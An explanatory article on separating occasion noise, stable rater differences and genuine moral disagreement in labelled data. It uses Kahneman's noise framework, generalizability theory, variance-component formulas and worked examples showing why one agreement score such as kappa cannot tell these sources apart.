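# Separating occasion noise, rater idiosyncrasy and genuine disagreement in moral labels

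## Why people's moral labels for the same case differ

A moral label is a person's recorded judgment about a moral case, such as a short scenario, a statement or a piece of text. The person (a rater, or in machine-learning papers an annotator) may rate how wrong an act is, say whether or not it is acceptable, or choose between two courses of action. Raters often label the same case differently, and one rater may label it differently the second time. To trace these differences to their sources, researchers have several raters judge the same cases more than once, then split the variance of the labels, a measure of their spread, into components.

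AI developers use people's moral labels both to train models and to test them. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022), Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues trained a language model to recognise which moral values a text expresses, such as care or loyalty, and scored it on how well it reproduced the label that most raters had chosen.

An invented case shows what can go wrong with such labels. A man dies in pain in hospital, and a nurse tells his family that he died peacefully. Three raters rate how wrong the lie was, from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong). Two weeks later they rate it again without seeing their earlier answers.

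| Rater | Day 1 | Day 15 | What lies behind the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | She thinks the lie was kind. On day 15 she was tired and irritable. |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | He agrees with Ana about the nurse, but he almost never goes below 4 and uses 5 for small faults. |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | She thinks the family had a right to the truth. |

Ana's two labels differ because she gave them on different days. Ben's labels differ from Ana's first one because of a habit, and Chloe's differ from it because of a moral view. Someone who collected labels only on day 15 would see 4, 5 and 5 and might report that the raters roughly agree. Asking the raters again shows that Ana's label changed, but it doesn't distinguish Ben's habit from Chloe's moral view.

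*Occasion noise* is variation in one rater's labels for an unchanged case from one sitting to another, without a lasting change of view. Ana's two labels alone can't rule out a lasting change, in which she came to think worse of the lie and kept that view. *Rater idiosyncrasy* is a stable difference between raters that comes from how they use the scale, how they read the case or some personal habit. *Genuine disagreement* is a stable difference between raters who understand the case and the question in the same way but still judge the case differently.

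### The noise framework

The best-known way of dividing up such variation comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021). They had in mind organisations such as courts, hospitals and insurance companies, where several professionals do the same job and any of them could be assigned a given case. They call anyone who assesses a case a judge.

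*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the book's categories in a table. System noise is the variability in judgments of the same case across an institution. One part of system noise is level noise, the variability in different judges' average judgments. A rater whose wrongness ratings average 5 when everyone else's average 4 adds to level noise. The rest of system noise is pattern noise, which statisticians would call a judge-by-case interaction. If we subtract the extra point from that rater's labels, she may still be harsher than others about lies to the bereaved and milder about queue-jumping.

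Pattern noise consists of stable pattern noise, which is a rater's departures on particular cases that recur whenever she judges those cases, and occasion noise, which is departures caused by something passing, such as fatigue or the weather. The terms are easy to confuse, and even Dlugos and colleagues, outside their table, equate pattern noise with one person's inconsistency over time, which is only occasion noise.

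Two equations tie the quantities together:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Each kind of noise is a standard deviation, in the units of the scale, and its square is a variance. When the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add, rather than their standard deviations. Suppose that on some rating scale level noise is 2 points, stable pattern noise 2 points and occasion noise 1 point. The squares are 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 9, so system noise is 3 points. Eliminating occasion noise would lower system noise only to the square root of 8, about 2.8 points. Squaring gives large components more weight, relative to small ones, than their sizes in points suggest.

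### Federal judges and sixteen cases

One of the book's main illustrations is a survey of US federal judges. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reported interviews held with 264 of them in autumn 1979. Each judge sentenced the same 16 hypothetical cases, eight bank robberies and eight frauds. A card for each case gave seven facts, including the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. Judges could combine prison time, supervision and a fine as they liked. Because every judge sentenced every case (a crossed design), differences between cases could not explain why one judge was harsher than another.

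The average prison term was 84 months. The researchers split the variance in prison time using the answers of 208 judges. Characteristics of the case accounted for 45% of the variance, and differences between the judges' own averages (level noise) accounted for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions. Most of that is pattern noise, but the figure also includes the way facts about a case combine for judges in general. For example, pleading guilty went with a shorter term for accomplices and a slightly longer one for ringleaders. Interactions between the judge and a single fact made up 22.8 of the 34 percentage points, and 11.7 of those points concerned the offence itself. Clancy and colleagues inferred that judges differ on how serious white-collar crime is compared with common crime.

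In this survey, well over two fifths of the variance in prison time depended on who was judging. Each judge saw each case only once, so the survey can't show how much of that variance would have persisted a month later. Clancy and colleagues illustrated instability over time with made-up figures, in which one judge gives an identical case four years, then six, then two. They said that their study dealt only with differences among judges, and that their results therefore probably understate the real disparity.

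Each judge answered in a single sitting, so the survey's figures already included passing influences, counted as other kinds of difference. If a judge misread one card, the error added to the 34%. A judge who was in a foul mood for the whole interview, which lasted ninety minutes on average, gave longer sentences in every case, and this added to the 21%. The survey measured stable and passing differences together and could not separate them.

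Studies that ask people the same questions twice show that occasion noise can be large. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons gave opinions on 19 test cases on two occasions. In 12 of the 19 cases, at least a fifth of the answers reversed. Some surgeons may have learned something in between, so not every reversal is necessarily occasion noise, but a researcher who had asked only once would have taken each answer for the surgeon's settled opinion.

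The judges interviewed in 1979 may also have put little effort into sentencing an imaginary robber described in a few lines. Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist at Cambridge, calls such answers "cheap talk". In *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2025), he and Justin Pickett studied a Polish judicial examination in which 232 candidates, with their careers at stake, had six and a half hours to sentence one defendant from a court file of more than 100 pages. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% of the candidates chose a suspended prison term, 30% community service, 9% an unsuspended term and 5% a fine. Careless reading can hardly explain that spread. But because each candidate sentenced one case once, Uhl and Pickett could measure only system noise. They couldn't tell whether a candidate who chose prison was severe with everyone, severe about this kind of offence, or influenced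 by something that day, such as a bad mood.

### Unwanted by whom?

Calling variation in judgments "noise" implies that it is bad. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defined noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments" and stressed the word "unwanted". If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, they cannot both be right. Kahneman said in the same interview that judges should be interchangeable and hand down the same sentence in the same case. A defendant can fairly complain if the length of a prison term depends on which judge is assigned.

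In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman limited this idea mainly to organisations that want to decide "with one voice" and said that nobody should want all film reviewers to be identical. Whether a set of moral labels is more like an organisation's decisions or a collection of film reviews depends on what the labels are for. A company that hires people to apply its content policy wants one voice, so a rater who keeps to a private standard is a problem. But if a research group wants to know what people think of the nurse's lie, and a third of the population sides with Chloe, a dataset that leaves out her view misrepresents the population.

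Kahneman's argument that noise does harm rests on an equation in which mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, and error presupposes a true value. He also pointed out that measuring noise requires no true value, since judgments visibly vary whether or not anyone knows the correct answer. Variation in moral labels can therefore be split into the same components, but it doesn't follow that all of the components are mistakes. For stable differences between moral raters, it is safer to use names that don't imply error. A *level difference* means that one rater judges all cases more harshly or leniently than others do, and a *stable pattern difference* means that a rater repeatedly departs from the others on particular cases.

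Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that machine-learning researchers commonly treat all disagreement between raters as noise. Work by Mokhberian and colleagues shows the effect on moral labels. They measured how widely raters' labels for each text were scattered and removed the texts with the most scatter. They also tried removing individual labels that did not match the labels on similar texts. One of their examples of a contested text is a tweet welcoming the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray, who died in 2015 following his arrest in Baltimore. They acknowledge that the tweet's labels depend on whether the rater supports the police, but their first method still discards it.

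Their classifiers did improve. Removing mismatched single labels helped on all three datasets, while removing the most contested texts helped on tweets, helped slightly on Reddit comments and did not help on news articles. But this supports the method less than it seems to, because the researchers filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, which removed the hard cases from the test set too. A model can score higher on such a test without getting better at the texts people disagree about. And since each text was labelled in a single round, nobody could tell whether the discarded labels were mistakes or sincere judgments.

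### What a retest can settle

Asking the same rater to judge the same case again, called a retest, separates occasion noise from stable differences between raters. Dividing those stable differences into rater idiosyncrasy and genuine disagreement requires further evidence about how raters understood the case, how they use the scale and what reasons they give.

Chew and colleagues invent two examples in which two raters judge, on two occasions, whether a remark is offensive. In both examples, one rater answers "offensive" each time and the other answers "not offensive" each time. For "You're being ridiculous", the labels differ because the raters have different thresholds for offensiveness. For "Whatever you say, boss", both raters believe that this kind of sarcasm is offensive, but one repeatedly fails to notice it. Retesting would not distinguish the two examples, however often it was repeated.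 Asking whether the raters stand by their labels on later review would, because the rater with the higher threshold does and the one who missed the sarcasm does not.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) similarly defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true internal judgment. By that definition, a label can be noise even if the rater would give it every time. Ben's 5 is arguably an example, since he thinks the nurse did almost nothing wrong, but everyone else would take his 5 to mean that she did.

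Level differences seem to reflect moral conviction as well as habit, so conviction shouldn't be attributed only to stable pattern differences. In the sentencing survey, Clancy and colleagues looked for characteristics of 116 of the judges that predicted their average prison term over all 16 cases, which measures only level. The predictors accounted for about 40% of the variance in those averages, though the variables were selected stepwise, which tends to overstate the fit. Judges who attached more importance to deterrence, or to keeping offenders off the streets, gave longer terms, and liberals gave shorter ones than conservatives. A good part of the difference in judges' harshness therefore seems to reflect their views about what punishment is for.

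Other differences in the same survey look more like Ben's. The judges also rated how severe various sentences were, and they disagreed about that too. Two judges could think a robbery equally serious and still impose very different terms, because one considered three years in prison crushing and the other considered it moderate. Two judges could also impose the same sentence while disagreeing about how serious the crime was, if their disagreement about the severity of the punishment happened to cancel that out. The same problem arises with damages. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, describes experiments in which people largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was but named very different sums.

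## The variance model and what each labelling design can separate

Researchers can ask whether a difference between raters comes from habit or conviction only once they know that the difference is stable. To find out, they need a model of what goes into a single label, and a labelling design that lets them pull the parts of the model apart. The usual model treats a label as a sum:

label = grand mean + case effect + rater effect + rater-by-case effect + rater-by-occasion effect + residual

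In symbols, for the label that rater r gives case c on occasion o:

Y(c,r,o) = μ + a(c) + b(r) + g(c,r) + h(r,o) + e(c,r,o)

The grand mean μ is the average over all cases, raters and occasions. Each later term is a departure from what the earlier terms predict. Ana's ratings of the nurse's lie, 2 on day 1 and 4 on day 15, can illustrate this with some invented numbers. Suppose the grand mean is 4 and raters on average give this lie 3.5, so the case effect is −0.5. Ana rates half a point below other people across all cases (rater effect −0.5), and she rates this lie a further point lower because she is especially lenient about kind lies (rater-by-case effect −1). Adding these effects to the grand mean gives 2, her label on day 1. On day 15 she was irritable and rated everything 1.5 points higher (rater-by-occasion effect +1.5). Something peculiar to this case on that day added another half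 point (residual +0.5), which brought her label to 4.

Each effect averages zero and has its own variance. As in the noise equations, the variances of uncorrelated effects add, so the total has five components:

total variance = s²c + s²r + s²cr + s²ro + s²e

| Term | Component | What it captures | Name in the noise framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case effect | s²c | Raters in general judge some cases more harshly than others | None; this is not noise |
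| Rater effect | s²r | Level differences | Level noise |
| Rater-by-case effect | s²cr | Stable pattern differences | Stable pattern noise |
| Rater-by-occasion effect | s²ro | A passing shift in everything a rater judges in one sitting | Occasion noise |
| Residual | s²e | A passing departure on one case, including slips, plus whatever the model omits | Occasion noise |

System noise² is the sum of the last four components. *Noise* and its summaries, such as *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a guide for radiation oncologists, count all occasion noise as pattern noise. That doesn't quite fit this model, because in data from a single sitting, as in the sentencing survey, a mood that affects every case appears as level noise.

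### Generalizability theory

The model comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Robert Brennan, a specialist in the field, considers the book authoritative but too difficult for most beginners. Richard Shavelson and Noreen Webb's 1991 primer is an easier introduction.

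Classical test theory divides a test score into a true score and a single error. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025; first published in 1992) explains how the newer theory divides that error by source. In Brennan's invented example, students write essays in response to several prompts, and several raters mark every essay. A *facet* is "a set of similar conditions of measurement", so the prompts form one facet and the raters another. The students are the *objects of measurement*, because the investigator wants to know their writing ability. Brennan supposes a variance of 0.25 for students, 0.02 for raters' strictness and 0.04 for the student-by-rater interaction, but 0.15 for the student-by-prompt interaction. An investigator with those figures should add prompts before adding raters.

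In moral labelling, the cases usually take the students' place as the objects of measurement, with raters and occasions as the facets. The mathematics doesn't require this, and Brennan points out that other things, such as school classes, can be the objects. In a survey of a population's moral views, the raters can be the objects, and then s²r and s²cr are part of what the survey measures, while s²ro and s²e remain error. A company that wants uniform judgments could use the same estimates but would count all four components as error.

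Differences between raters can account for more of the variance in scores than differences between the things they rate. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) applied 880 configurations of language models to interviews with 189 people. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in total symptom scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5%. A study using only one model could not have measured the variance due to model choice.

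A facet is *random* if the investigator treats its conditions as a sample from a larger set and wants to draw conclusions about that set. It is *fixed* if the conditions in the study are the only ones that matter. If three moderators do all the labelling for a small forum and nobody will replace them, raters are a fixed facet. In most moral datasets the raters stand for other people, and the equations below treat both raters and cases as random. This assumes that the sample represents the larger set, which can be doubtful. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) treated two human markers and seven AI systems as representative of a larger set of raters, though four of the seven systems were versions of ChatGPT. Moral raters who all come from one crowdwork site may also be unrepresentative.

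### Four labelling designs

The cheapest design collects one label per case. If a different rater labels each case, the variance of the labels contains all five components, and the data can't separate them. If one rater labels everything in one sitting, her strictness and her mood are the same in every label and add nothing to the variance. The labels may vary less as a result, but the variance between cases is now s²c + s²cr + s²e, so her personal views about particular cases can't be told apart from features of the cases. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". When a facet has only one condition in the data, analysts can't see its influence, and they tend to understate error and overstate reliability.

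It can be hard to find out whether more than one person labelled each item in a dataset. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) complain that publications introducing such benchmarks are often vague about this.

In a second design, several raters each judge every case once, in a single sitting, as the federal judges did in the 1979 sentencing survey. This design isolates s²c, because averaging over many raters cancels their individual departures. Differences between the raters' averages reflect s²r + s²ro, and the remaining variance is s²cr + s²e.

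Kejriwal and colleagues used this kind of data, with at most one label from each rater for each prompt, and they acknowledge that occasion noise is hard to separate in it. They first compute pattern noise as the standard deviation of the prompts' average labels, which in the model above reflects mainly the case effect. As they point out, this formula would give about 0.49 even if raters agreed perfectly that 60 of 100 sentences were plausible and 40 were not. Their replacement takes the standard deviation of the labels for each prompt, and then the standard deviation of those figures. It gives zero when everyone agrees, but also when raters split evenly on every prompt, which is as much disagreement as yes-or-no labels allow. Neither formula estimates the rater-by-case component, so the results aren't comparable with pattern noise from other audits.

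In the third design, one rater judges the same cases in two or more sittings, and her labels for each case are compared. The average change across cases reflects a shift in her general severity, the rater-by-occasion effect. The variation around that average reflects the residual, and half the variance of the changes estimates s²e, because each change contains the residuals of two labels. Two sittings give only one average change, so an estimate of s²ro from it is very unreliable. Because nobody else judged the cases, this design cannot separate s²c from s²cr or estimate s²r, and its estimate of s²e applies only to this rater. A lab that relies on one expert labeller could still use such a retest to learn how far to trust a single label of hers.

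Only the fourth design, in which several raters judge several cases more than once, can estimate every component, and only if the raters repeat their judgements in different sittings.

| Design | What the data can estimate | What stays mixed or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One label per case, a different rater each time | The total | All five components mixed |
| One label per case, one rater, one sitting | s²c + s²cr + s²e, as a sum | s²r and s²ro hidden |
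| Several raters, every case once, one sitting each | s²c | s²r with s²ro; s²cr with s²e |
| One rater, every case in several sittings | That rater's s²ro and s²e | s²c with s²cr; s²r hidden |
| Several raters, every case repeated within one sitting | s²c, s²cr and s²e | s²r with s²ro |
| Several raters, every case repeated in separate sittings | All five | None, if the model holds |

Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, collected repeat ratings within one sitting. In their first experiment, participants rated 84 voices or 84 faces from 1 to 9 on one characteristic, such as age or trustworthiness, then rated them all again in a new random order. The second ratings let them separate personal taste (the rater-by-case component) from inconsistency. With single ratings, they could not have distinguished a listener who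 reliably distrusted husky voices from one who answered carelessly. For voices, listeners' shared impressions outweighed personal taste in ratings of gender, age and health, while the two contributed about equally to ratings of trustworthiness and friendliness.

### Expected mean squares

Suppose R raters each judge C cases k times, and ignore session-wide moods for now. Analysis of variance, the standard method for splitting variation by source, turns the labels into four *mean squares*. A mean square is a sum of squared departures divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of departures that are free to vary. The expected value of each mean square depends on the variance components, and the analyst solves for them by subtraction.

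| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | How to get the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | C − 1 | s²e + k·s²cr + kR·s²c | s²c = (MS cases − MS interaction) / kR |
| Raters | R − 1 | s²e + k·s²cr + kC·s²r | s²r = (MS raters − MS interaction) / kC |
| Rater-by-case interaction | (C − 1)(R − 1) | s²e + k·s²cr | s²cr = (MS interaction − MS residual) / k |
| Residual | CR(k − 1) | s²e | s²e = MS residual |

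In the bottom row, the k labels that one rater gives to one case differ only through the residual, so their spread estimates s²e. The average of those k labels varies with the residual, which contributes s²e/k, and with the rater's stable departure on that case, which contributes s²cr. Analysis of variance works on the scale of single labels, so it multiplies the sum of these variances by k, which gives s²e + k·s²cr. A rater's average over all her labels has three sources of variance: s²r, s²cr/C from the particular cases and s²e/(kC) from the residuals. Multiplying their sum by kC, the number of labels in the average, gives the row for raters. The row for cases works in the same way, with R in place of C.

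When k = 1, the residual has CR × 0 = 0 degrees of freedom and so no mean square, and the interaction's expected mean square becomes s²e + s²cr. If that sum is 0.9, the raters may have firm, conflicting views about the cases (s²cr = 0.9, s²e = 0), or they may have no lasting views about particular cases and be answering erratically (s²cr = 0, s²e = 0.9). Every mean square in the table would have the same expected value in both situations. The case and rater components can still be estimated, because the analyst calculates them by subtracting the whole interaction mean square.

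Adding raters and cases makes the 0.9 more precise but does not separate its components. Brennan stresses that repeating a study does not remove confounding built into its design. He gives the example of testing organisations that cite high correlations between raters across many analyses as proof that essay scoring is reliable, even though each analysis used only one prompt and so has the same flaw. Ten rounds of moral labelling in which no rater sees the same case twice have a similar flaw.

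Brennan suggests running a smaller auxiliary study with at least two conditions of the missing facet, which here means asking some of the raters to judge some of the cases again. Subtracting that study's estimate of s²e from the large study's interaction mean square gives an estimate of s²cr, provided that the retested raters and cases resemble the rest. If nobody can run such a study, he recommends reporting the ends of the range, which for s²cr in the example are 0 and 0.9.

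### A mood that lasts the whole session

Suppose Ana rates fifty cases on day 15, and her irritability adds 1.5 points to every rating. If that is her only session, she looks like a strict rater. Having her rate the cases again an hour later won't help, because she is still irritable. Her two labels for each case match, the residual looks small, and an analyst concludes that Ana is strict and consistent. Repeats within one session measure only the noise that changes from minute to minute. The session-wide shift, s²ro, goes entirely into the rater component. Lavan and Sutherland's experiment took five to ten minutes, so any mood a listener brought to it would have affected both ratings. They were already cautious about the rater component, because it can reflect how people use a scale, and drew their conclusions about personal taste from the interaction alone.

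A misreading can last through a session too. A rater who overlooks the word "not" may well overlook it again half an hour later. If the case is repeated only within that session, the misreading will look like a stable pattern difference, although she might read the case correctly the following week.

Repeats in separate sessions solve this only if the analysis includes a term for sessions. If each rater judges all the cases once in each of k sessions and the analyst still uses the four-row table, the residual mean square estimates s²e + s²ro, the correct total for occasion noise. But subtracting the mean squares gives an estimate of s²r that is too high by s²ro/k and an estimate of s²cr that is too low by the same amount. With two sessions and an s²ro of 0.2, the analysis wrongly assigns 0.1 squared scale points of variance to the levels instead of the stable patterns.

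The remedy is a fifth row, for sessions within raters, which compares each rater's session averages with one another. It has R(k − 1) degrees of freedom and an expected mean square of s²e + C·s²ro. The residual keeps the other R(k − 1)(C − 1) degrees of freedom and now estimates s²e alone. To get s²ro, the analyst subtracts the residual mean square from the session mean square and divides by C. The row for raters also gains C·s²ro, so its formula becomes

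s²r = (MS raters − MS interaction − MS sessions + MS residual) / kC

A project can separate a rater's lasting level from her mood without repeating cases, by having the same raters come back on another day and all judge a new batch. A strict rater will again rate above the others, while one who was irritable the first time probably won't. Repeated cases are necessary to separate a rater's stable patterns from her passing reactions to particular cases. A project that can collect few repeats can therefore still learn about s²ro, with little extra effort, by spreading its ordinary labelling over several days.

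It is hard to say how large session-wide shifts are in moral labelling. Research on psychological questionnaires calls them *transient error*. *Beyond alpha* (Ilies, 2003) found it in measures of cognition, personality and emotional traits, especially emotional traits. Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability coefficient, misses this error because it is calculated from a single session. In *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error*, Vispoel, Lee and Chen (2026) warn that one session cannot separate a person's lasting trait from their state that day, so they gave 1,796 students the same questionnaire twice, a week apart.

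*The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports experiments that deliberately changed people's moods. The effects on answers about working conditions were generally small, with average answers differing by less than 4%. Mood mattered mainly for questions that asked people to evaluate something, such as how satisfied they were, or that concerned social relations. "How wrong was this?" asks people to evaluate how others treat one another, so the small effects on neutrally worded questions offer little reassurance about moral ratings.

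The most informative design repeats questions both within and between sessions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) had participants choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and six of the choices appeared twice in each of five sessions. If a participant's answers differ much more between sessions than within one, momentary slips can't fully explain the difference. If they differ no more between sessions, there is no evidence of a session-wide shift or a change of view. Many participants drop out of such studies. Of 1,410 participants in this one, only 132 completed all five sessions, and the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three. Those who stayed may well be more careful than those who dropped out, in which case the study would understate the noise in ordinary labels.

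### Where moral labels strain the assumptions

The subtractions are valid only if the effects are uncorrelated, and a bounded scale tends to correlate them. A rater who gives most wrongs a 7 can't give a higher rating to one she finds especially bad, so her stable pattern differences look smaller than those of a rater who stays near the middle. Raters may also not be independent of one another. If a third of them share Chloe's view that families have a right to the truth, those raters will depart from the average on the same cases in the same direction. The component s²cr measures the size of such departures, but it can't distinguish two moral camps from many unrelated personal views. To tell these apart, an analyst has to look at which raters depart together.

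Repeated labels also need to be independent of each other, and memory threatens this. A rater who recognises a case may repeat her earlier answer to seem consistent, which lowers s²e and raises s²cr, so memory can be mistaken for moral conviction. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also about kidney patients, placed six repeated choices among the 60 in each session, swapping the patients from left to right and reordering their features so that participants would be less likely to notice. Repeats are easy to disguise in this way when the cases are short descriptions with interchangeable features, but harder when they are memorable stories, such as one about a nurse and a dying man.

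The model has a single s²e, which assumes that noise is the same for every rater and every case. That is doubtful for moral cases. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants rated six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, then rated them again six to eight days later. The share who changed their rating ranged from 30% to 56% across dilemmas. Part of this gap could come from the scale, since ratings near an end have little room to move in one direction. Two of the six kidney choices in *Moral Change or Noise?* also drew more stable answers than the other four. When noise is unequal, the estimate of s²e is an average that may not fit any actual case. An analyst who applies it to an unusually noisy case will mistake some of the raters' own inconsistency for disagreement between them.

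Finally, the model assumes that nothing lasting happens between occasions. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, explain that researchers treat occasions as random when no session has a special meaning and any session could replace another. A rater who thinks the lie over and permanently changes her mind breaks that assumption, and the model counts her change as occasion noise. Practice breaks the assumption too. A National Academies volume on testing soldiers, *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), warns of order effects when people take the same test twice and recommends preparing them beforehand. Moral raters may also need some practice cases before they settle into a scale, or their first session will differ from later ones for reasons that have little to do with mood.

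An event between sessions can also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. If a real nurse's deception makes the news, most raters may judge the invented nurse more harshly in the second session. The model has no term for a change that raters share, so the analysis divides it between the residual and the session effects, as if each rater had changed independently. If all raters work on the same dates, an analyst can add one term for a shift common to all cases and another for a shift on a particular case. The data seldom allow this when raters choose their own dates.

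## Why one agreement score cannot tell noise from disagreement

Few labelling projects estimate any of these components. Projects that check their labels usually report a pooled agreement statistic, a single number for how well raters agree across a dataset. According to *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), researchers who study AI in education often treat this number as the main test of whether labels are good enough to use. Yet the number can be the same whether the raters hold opposing moral views or have no settled views.

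### What the scores compare

*Percent agreement* is the share of pairs of labels for the same case that match. It is easy to understand, but it is high whenever one answer is very common. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two raters who each chose that category at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

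Most other scores for categories correct for this in the same way:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The scores differ in how they define chance. *Cohen's kappa* compares two raters and estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. In Artstein and Poesio's worked example, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so they would agree by chance on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the items. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35.

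*Fleiss' kappa* handles any number of raters. Observed agreement is the share of label pairs that match, averaged over cases, and expected agreement is calculated from everyone's pooled labels. The two people in the example used "statement" for 35% of their labels, which makes expected agreement 0.545 and the score 0.34.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The analyst decides how much each kind of mismatch counts, so a 2 against a 7 can count for more than a 2 against a 3. Artstein and Poesio show that if mismatches are weighted by the squared difference between the labels, alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance within cases to the total variance. For yes-or-no labels, alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa. It can also be computed when raters judge only some of the cases.

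The *intraclass correlation*, the usual score for graded ratings, is the share of the total variance that lies between cases. In the notation of the variance model, the version for a single rating and absolute agreement is

s²c / (s²c + s²r + s²cr + s²ro + s²e)

The last four components appear in the correlation only as a sum. If ratings have a case variance of 1 squared scale point and a total variance of 2.5, the correlation is 0.4, whether the other 1.5 is all occasion noise, all level differences or any mixture. For the prison terms in the 1979 sentencing survey, the intraclass correlation would have been 0.45 or a little more, and nobody could have worked out from it how much the judges differed in general severity.

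### Three datasets with one score

Suppose a very large number of raters say whether each of many acts is wrong. Half the acts are more serious, and each gets the answer "wrong" from 70% of the raters. The other half are milder, and each gets that answer from 30%. At least three different groups of people could produce those percentages.

In dataset A, no rater has a settled view. Each rater says "wrong" with probability 0.7 for a graver case and 0.3 for a milder one. If she sees the same case again, she answers with the same probability, independently of her first answer.

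In dataset B, each rater has a fixed view of each case and gives it every time. A rater's views are unrelated across cases, so knowing her view of one case doesn't help predict her view of another.

In dataset C, 30% of the raters call every act wrong, 30% call none wrong, and the remaining 40% call only the more serious acts wrong. Every rater gives the same answers on a retest.

Two raters agree when both say "wrong" or both say "not wrong". The probability of this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for both kinds of case in every dataset. Half of all the labels are "wrong", so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.58 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.16. The table also shows the variance components when "wrong" is coded as 1 and "not wrong" as 0.

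| | A: no settled views | B: fixed, unrelated views | C: strict, lenient and middle groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Fleiss' kappa, alpha and intraclass correlation | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Agreement on a retest | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Case variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Level differences | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Stable pattern differences | 0 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
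| Occasion noise | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

The case averages, 0.7 and 0.3, each lie 0.2 from the overall average of 0.5, so the case variance is 0.04. The variance among the labels for a single case is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which brings the total variance to 0.25. The intraclass correlation, 0.04 / 0.25, and alpha, 1 − 0.21 / 0.25, are both 0.16. In C, the raters' own averages are 1, 0 and 0.5. Their variance is 0.15, which leaves 0.06 of the 0.21 for stable patterns.

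An analyst can calculate Fleiss' kappa from just the number of raters who chose each label for each case. Artstein and Poesio point out that these counts don't show who gave which label. Anyone who restores the names can identify C immediately, because more than half of its raters give the same answer for every case.

Knowing which rater gave each answer does not help distinguish A from B. In a single round of labelling, each rater's answers in either dataset look like independent draws with odds of 70 to 30 or 30 to 70. The two datasets have the same probability distribution, so no statistic calculated from one round can distinguish them. A retest distinguishes them easily, because 42% of the answers change in A and none change in B.

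Some of the other scores do differ in C. Cohen's kappa is about 0.16 for nearly every pair of raters in A and B. In C it is 1 for two raters from the middle group and 0 for most other pairs. (It is undefined, zero divided by zero, when both raters call everything wrong or both call nothing wrong.) A wide spread of kappas across pairs is therefore worth investigating. But researchers often report only the average, which in C is about 0.20 over the pairs that have a value, hardly different from the 0.16 in A and B.

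The *consistency* version of the intraclass correlation leaves level differences out of the denominator. It rises to 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40 in C and stays at 0.16 in A and B. A large gap between the consistency and absolute-agreement versions indicates level differences, although some of those may be moods if the data come from a single sitting. Other versions apply to the average of several ratings. With ten raters per case, the absolute-agreement figure rises from 0.16 to 0.66 in all three datasets, even though individual raters agree with each other no more than before.

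### Scores from real labels

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) reports a kappa of 0.16 for tweets that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful or not. Percent agreement was 72%, and Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare categories, was 0.58. Only about 14% of the tweets were hateful, which lowers kappa.

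Rahman and colleagues expected raters to disagree about hate speech, so they checked whether each rater's own answers were consistent. Raters marked any derogatory or violent language and the group it was aimed at, then judged the tweet as a whole. The overall judgment was consistent with the earlier answers for 94.5% of the tweets, and the researchers discarded the rest. This check catches some careless answers, but it takes place within one sitting, so it can't replace a retest on another day. The labels could come from people like those in A, B or C, but more likely come from some mixture.

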